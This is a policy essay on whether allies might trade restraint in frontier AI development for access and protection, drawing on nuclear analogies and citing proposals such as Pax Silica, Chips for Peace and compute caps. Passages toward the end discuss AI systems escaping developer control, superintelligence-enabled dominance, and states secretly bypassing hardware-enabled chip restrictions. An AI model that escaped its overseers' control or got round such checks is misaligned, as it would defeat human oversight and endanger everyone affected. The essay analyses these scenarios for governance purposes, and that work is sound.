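Suppose, again with invented numbers, that N is 50, C is 20 and G is 60 for some state, so that a model of its own is worth 30 after costs. Without a fallback, the state stays out of frontier development only if it puts *a* at 50% or more. If an open model is worth 40 to it, the left side is at least 40 even when *a* is zero, so the state never builds. Open Chinese models would then restrain it more reliably than any American promise. Washington would also have less to threaten the state with, because it would lose only 20 instead of 60 if American access ended.

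Brookings makes the same point in commercial terms, noting that cheap Chinese models weaken the case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. But regulators and security services may refuse to allow a Chinese system inside a power grid or a hospital, however cheap it is, and for those uses O could be close to zero. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models. Copies already downloaded would keep working but, like any other copy, would become outdated.

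### Pax Silica

The closest thing to an AI alliance is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and chips to computing and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed EU membership, but the EU joined in late June, while Washington was denying Europeans access to Fable and Mythos. The cut-off evidently did not make European governments less willing to work with the United States. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, summed up their position for Axios: they would join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't".

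No member of Pax Silica appears to have promised not to build frontier models, although some proposals for an AI treaty would ask states for such a promise. Membership also does not appear to guarantee access to American models. Japan, South Korea and the EU are all spending public money on models or the computing to train them, and none has had to hide it. Pax Silica therefore lacks both halves of the nuclear bargain. Its members cooperate on supplies, and most stay behind the frontier because catching up costs too much.

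Washington may also want these countries to stay out of competing AI initiatives. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a broader American statement on AI from June. Brookings describes the letter in detail. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment, and a country cannot combine it with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had signed the declaration and joined the organization.

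The draft does not name China, however, and Brookings worries that the wording could also cover a joint European and Asian effort unrelated to Beijing. That reading is reasonable, but the draft is weak evidence of a policy because it is undated, Reuters could not establish whether the department would ever send it, and the department declined to comment. If Washington did use the rule against a joint model project, this would be close to alliance coercion, using supplies rather than troops as leverage.

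### Buying, trading or building together

Buying access under contract is the cheapest course for a middle power. It can buy from several suppliers and insist that its software be portable, so that it can switch models at short notice. It can also ask a supplier to resist a cut-off. Microsoft, for example, has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. Such a promise is worth having, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than the 18 days that the June controls lasted, and a company has to obey an export order in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it complied with the directive the same day despite disagreeing with it.

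A contract with a company therefore cannot guarantee access unless the American government also binds itself. It might do so along the lines of the letter of 26 June, which named entities that no longer needed a licence. A standing list of allied ministries, hospitals and grid operators that Washington could change only after several months' notice would be more reliable than anything allies have now. A later president could still cancel it, because it would be an executive promise, but several months' notice would be long enough for allies to switch to another model.

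An ally could also trade computing capacity for access. American companies need electricity and sites for data centres, and a country with both could ask for priority use of the models that run there. President Trump seems to value such resources, since he complained in an interview with Axios that Britain was not tapping the energy in the North Sea. The arrangement would work a little like American troops in West Germany, because it would put something valuable to the guarantor on the ally's soil and make leaving harder. It would be a weaker tie than troops, because the company could recover from the loss of an idle data centre and the ally could not run the models without the company's consent.

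Europe, Japan and South Korea also have bargaining power because they make the lithography machines, memory chips and materials on which American AI depends. Brookings advises them not to use these goods to pressure the United States, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The advice is sound about public threats. But American officials know where the machines come from, and this may make them more careful even if nobody mentions it, much as Japan's nuclear latency probably does.

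The third course is to build together, and Brookings prefers a limited version that it calls "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, transport, hospitals and power grids, where they have good industrial data and buyers care who controls the system, rather than try to match the United States everywhere. The aim would be to have enough alternatives that no single cut-off could force them to obey.

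Some parts of a joint allied effort to build AI models already exist. Noetra, a Japanese venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and industrial machines. South Korea pays domestic groups to compete in building national models. The research group Epoch AI included four Korean models from the first half of 2026 in its list of notable models, though none equals the best American or Chinese systems. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. It hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could supply tens of billions.

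Access to chips may be a bigger obstacle than money. Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, which leaves it exposed to American export rules, and Mistral relies on Nvidia too. Brookings thinks Washington might respond to a joint project by attaching conditions to chip licences or by using security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. It recommends stockpiling chips and supporting Japanese and Korean manufacturers, but concedes that this would not close the gap. Washington needed French cooperation to stop South Korea's plutonium plant, but it could slow Noetra just by delaying a licence for an American company.

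## Proposals to exchange protection for restraint in AI development

Unlike Pax Silica, several proposed agreements call for states to show some restraint in developing frontier AI. Many borrow from nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. None of the main proposals copies the nuclear guarantee exactly. In return for restraint, some offer chips, some a promise not to attack, and others only the restraint of other states.

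### Chips in return for inspections

The NPT allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept international inspections. Belfield (2024) proposes a similar rule for advanced AI chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of these chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found to meet common safety and security standards. The agency would begin by checking companies' published policies and might later monitor chips remotely and inspect data centres.

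A state that passed inspection could buy the chips and train frontier models. In return for this access, it would give up only unsupervised development, and it would get no promise of defence. The NPT requires a state to give up much more, since West Germany could not build a bomb however many inspectors it admitted.

The agreement would depend on the few countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, might antagonise China, and could seem as unfair as the NPT. Another weakness is that suppliers could still refuse to sell to a buyer that passed inspection. Similarly, the United States stopped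 South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant even though South Korea had ratified the NPT in 1975.

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, offers compensation more openly. According to Hatz, its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI broadly and withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. *Sharing the AI Windfall* quotes O'Keefe as saying that benefits would be shared to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also lists other motives for sharing benefits, including economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination. A government acting on those motives would have no reason to ask for restraint in return.

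### A promise not to attack

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a different fear, that one state's lead in AI could leave every other state defenceless. They propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or block uses that break agreed rules.

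One use would be to support what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The leading state would go on developing AI but promise not to use it to threaten other states. It might forgo technology that undermined their nuclear deterrents, which would also help allies under a nuclear umbrella, or it might forgo powerful new non-nuclear weapons for attack. Other states would then lose their reason to strike its AI programme pre-emptively. Verifying the promise about nuclear deterrents could mean monitoring a country's whole research system. For the promise about non-nuclear weapons, Aarne and Petrie imagine drones that verifiably refuse to take part in an offensive, which they count among their most speculative ideas.

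Despite its name, a sovereignty guarantee resembles a negative security assurance, because the leader promises not to harm others but does not promise to defend them. Russia gave Ukraine assurances of this kind in 1994.

The alternative to a sovereignty guarantee is a balance-of-power guarantee, which would stop any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power used in training, share the leading models, or give each bloc a veto over the others' largest projects. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer the sovereignty guarantee, since it lets them keep most of their advantage. Lagging states may prefer the balance of power and should press for it early, because they may be too weak to object if they wait until someone invents an unforeseen weapon.

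*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that, before either the United States or China has won the AI race, both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no incentive to share. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but it also means that an early promise needs something besides the winner's goodwill to enforce it.

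### Limits for everyone, or only for some

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which China and the NATO members would cap the computing power used to train any one model. Each signatory would forgo larger training runs in return for the same restraint from the others. Finke assumes that no signatory could switch off another's chips, so signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

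His main subject is how such an agreement should end. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. They mostly cover withdrawal by individual members. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end.

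A signatory could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The notice period suits the United States better than Germany or Japan. American companies could resume larger training runs almost at once, but a middle power that had closed its only serious laboratory could not rebuild it in four months.

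The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, proposes a stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research, and members would keep the safe AI applications they already had. MIRI argues that the coalition would not need every country to join, because it could restrain outsiders through its control of chips, chip factories and cloud computing. The agreement would mainly deny outsiders access to these resources and offer them little compensation.

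*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "nonproliferation" more narrowly, to mean keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences naming the buyer, and officials would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. The strategy does not ask Germany or Japan to forgo anything, and so offers them nothing in return. Great powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, first through cyberattacks and, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. Inspections would help them distinguish such a project from ordinary commercial AI. In the terms used for nuclear weapons, the threat of sabotage raises C, the cost of building.

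### When a middle power would build

Suppose that a middle power is deciding whether to join several others in building a frontier model. It values the model at N = 100, and its share of the cost is C = 55, so joining is worth 45. If it stays out, a guarantor offers access to its own models, worth A = 40, and protection, worth G = 30. Protection could mean help against an attack or a sovereignty guarantee. There are also side benefits of S = 5. With *a* and *p* again standing for the chances that access and protection continue, the state stays out if

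aA + pG + S ≥ N − C

The table gives the left side for different chances. The state builds whenever the figure is below 45.

| | Protection 80% likely | Protection 50% likely | Protection 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access 90% likely | 65, stays out | 56, stays out | 47, stays out |
| Access 60% likely | 53, stays out | 44, builds | 35, builds |
| Access 30% likely | 41, builds | 32, builds | 23, builds |

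With these numbers, reliable access is enough to keep the state out even if it has little faith in protection. If access is only 30% likely to continue, the state would have to be about 93% sure of protection to stay out.

The table assumes that a state that builds loses both benefits. This is doubtful for access, because AI companies want customers, and Japan, South Korea and the EU already fund their own models while buying American ones. Suppose a state that builds still has a 50% chance of access, compared with 90% for a state that stays out. Access then adds only (0.9 − 0.5) × 40 = 16 to the value of restraint, instead of 36. In the middle column, the total drops from 56 to 36, and the state builds. France was in a similar position with its bomb in the 1950s. A guarantor that wants to use access to encourage restraint must be prepared to cut off states that build, even if they are paying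 customers.

### Who would need persuading

Most states need no persuading, because they could not build a frontier model. If the state in the example had to pay for a model alone, C might be 120. Building would then be worth −20, so the state would stay out without any offer. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Lower wages or cheaper land would not help other states much, because computing equipment costs about the same everywhere and accounts for the large majority of a data centre's capital cost (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

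A guarantor has little reason to offer protection in return for a promise that requires no sacrifice from the other side. But such promises can become valuable later if AI development becomes cheaper or several states pool their money. Many countries signed the NPT decades before they could have built a bomb.

The United States and China would have to give up the most, and they have no protector to compensate them. Each could instead receive the other's restraint. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice between keeping an agreement and breaking it to race ahead. They find that even a 10% chance of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement, if winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and the first side to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning.

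A simplified version gives nearly the same answer. The present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe zero. Without any danger of catastrophe, a government with a 75% chance of victory would expect 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 from breaking the agreement, slightly more than the 1 it gets from keeping it. An 11% chance of catastrophe lowers that to about 1. But the result depends on both governments believing the danger is that high. A government that puts the chance at 2% would expect about 1.10 from racing and would break the agreement.

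The leading state in AI might even compensate its rival. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China threatens war unless American AI development slows. The United States accepts monitoring, and China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. In the nuclear bargain between allies, by contrast, the weaker state held back and the stronger one compensated it.

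The countries that make chips and chip-making machines would also need persuading, since most of these proposals fail without them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the proposal treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues, although they would bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. He is probably right. Taiwan, for example, has had no American defence treaty since 1980 and could reasonably ask for one.

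*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial…* proposes that middle powers form a coalition to persuade other states to show restraint. The coalition would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. It would restrict trade in AI with states outside the coalition, and impose heavier sanctions as those states came closer to superintelligence. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. According to the proposal, even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thought it was about to win. Many members would also rely for protection on the states they were asking to show restraint.

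### Testing the nuclear comparison

Critics cited by Hatz object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI is useful throughout the economy, hard to detect, largely privately controlled, and developing fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be valuable because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Six differences between the two technologies matter most for a security guarantee.

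A state that agreed not to develop frontier models could still use them. This would reduce its sacrifice, which would otherwise probably be greater than that of forgoing nuclear weapons, because AI has far more civilian value. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…* adds that the makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the gains. Most of the money might go to the owners of factories, skills and brands, many of them outside the United States. If so, a country could grow rich using foreign models, as many have using foreign software. But this depends on competition between suppliers, since a single supplier could charge its foreign customers much more.

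A supplier can also cut off access remotely in peacetime, as Washington did in June 2026. No guarantor could switch off nuclear protection this way. The best reply is that allies can judge the reliability of access from frequent use. Japan can see how often its access fails and how long each interruption lasts, whereas no ally ever found out whether an American president would fight a nuclear war for it. A good record would still be weak evidence of how the supplier would act in a crisis, when it might want all its computing capacity for itself.

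A government that guarantees an ally access to AI models may be promising something it does not own, because private companies hold the models. The nuclear case was partly similar. Companies also sold the nuclear technology that allies wanted, and in the 1970s governments made a West German firm cancel its contract with Taiwan. But a government can license or forbid a sale more easily than it can force one, so an access guarantee would need a law or contract that also bound the company.

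Attacks with AI may be hard to trace. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a hacker who spoils a training run can leave few signs, because such runs are unpredictable anyway. Suppose that an attacker who crippled an ally's power grid would gain 10 if the guarantor did not retaliate and lose 30 if it did. Deterring the attack would require a more than 25% chance of retaliation, compared with about 1% in the earlier nuclear example. If the guarantor identifies the attacker half the time and then acts in 40% of those cases, the chance of retaliation is only 20%, which is too low. But a guarantor can also help its ally repair software flaws without knowing who the attacker is. If better defences cut the attacker's gain to 5, the threshold falls to about 14%, and a 20% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack.

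A superpower that protects an ally may also threaten it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the strategy of siding with a superpower and hoping that it respects its allies after it wins the AI race the "Vassal's Wager". An ally would have no recourse against a protector with superintelligence. Nuclear history offers a partial precedent, since the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, an ally under its nuclear umbrella. American allies had less to fear from their protector, partly because the United States needed their help against the Soviet Union.

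Forethought proposes demanding that the United States build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be a small sacrifice for the United States if it had no wish to conquer anyone. But Forethought acknowledges that, to be binding, the design would have to survive retraining, new laws and even an attempt by the American military to destroy the data centres. The United States would have to give up control of its most powerful technology permanently, and it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that.

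Finally, no guarantee can protect an ally from an AI system that escapes its developer's control. This is the most serious objection, because both access and protection assume that the guarantor controls what it has built. The best reply is that restraint could make an escape less likely, because fewer developers would be rushing. Suppose the middle power in the table would lose 500 from an escape, and the chance of one is 10% if the state stays out and 12% if it joins the race. Building then adds 10 to its expected loss, and it would stay out in three more of the nine cases.

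That argument does little to reduce the first 10%, which comes from the leaders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of losing control as high if the United States races ahead with a national project, and low only if countries jointly halt dangerous development. On that view, an ally worried about AI escaping control should ask its guarantor for restraint before access.

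### Making the promise harder to break

Joint custody of an AI model would be the most far-reaching arrangement. A leading state could use the processors that Aarne and Petrie describe to place a copy of its model on an ally's chips. The ally could use the model privately but not extract it, and the leading state could not take it back. Unlike the coded locks on American bombs in Europe, which restrain the host countries, these processors would also restrain the supplier.

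Two blocs that did not trust each other could each make one of a pair of processors, and the chip would stop working whenever their outputs differed. The technology does not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them. They also worry that one state might secretly find a flaw that let it bypass the restrictions on its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted.

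An ally could also store hardware. Belfield warns that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they become outdated within months or years. A reserve therefore cannot keep an ally at the frontier, but old chips can still run an old model. Suppose the middle power in the table has a stored copy of a model that would be worth 25 to it after a cut-off. With access 60% likely and protection 50% likely, the 40% chance of a cut-off means the copy adds 0.4 × 25 = 10. This raises the total from 44 to 54, and the state no longer builds. The supplier would have to allow the ally to keep the copy.

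Mutual dependence is easier to arrange. Forethought proposes that allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for frontier access. They could also invest in American AI companies and host their data centres. Chatham House points to the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to gain access to advanced models. It depends on American technology, but Washington also values it as a partner. This leverage may not last, because the United States would need its allies much less once it could make its own chips or had a decisive military lead.

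Plan A relies on mutual dependence between rivals. According to Friedman, it would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so each side's computing would be within the other's reach. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that either government could then cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A country that depended less on computing might gain from doing so.

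Forethought also suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This raises a version of de Gaulle's question, because an ally such as the Netherlands would have to attack a nuclear power over a broken contract. Automatic trade penalties would be more credible. The allies could agree in advance to suspend exports of chip-making machines and materials if Washington cut off access without the promised notice. Each ally would lose sales, and American officials might retaliate, but no one would have to decide during a crisis whether to start a war.
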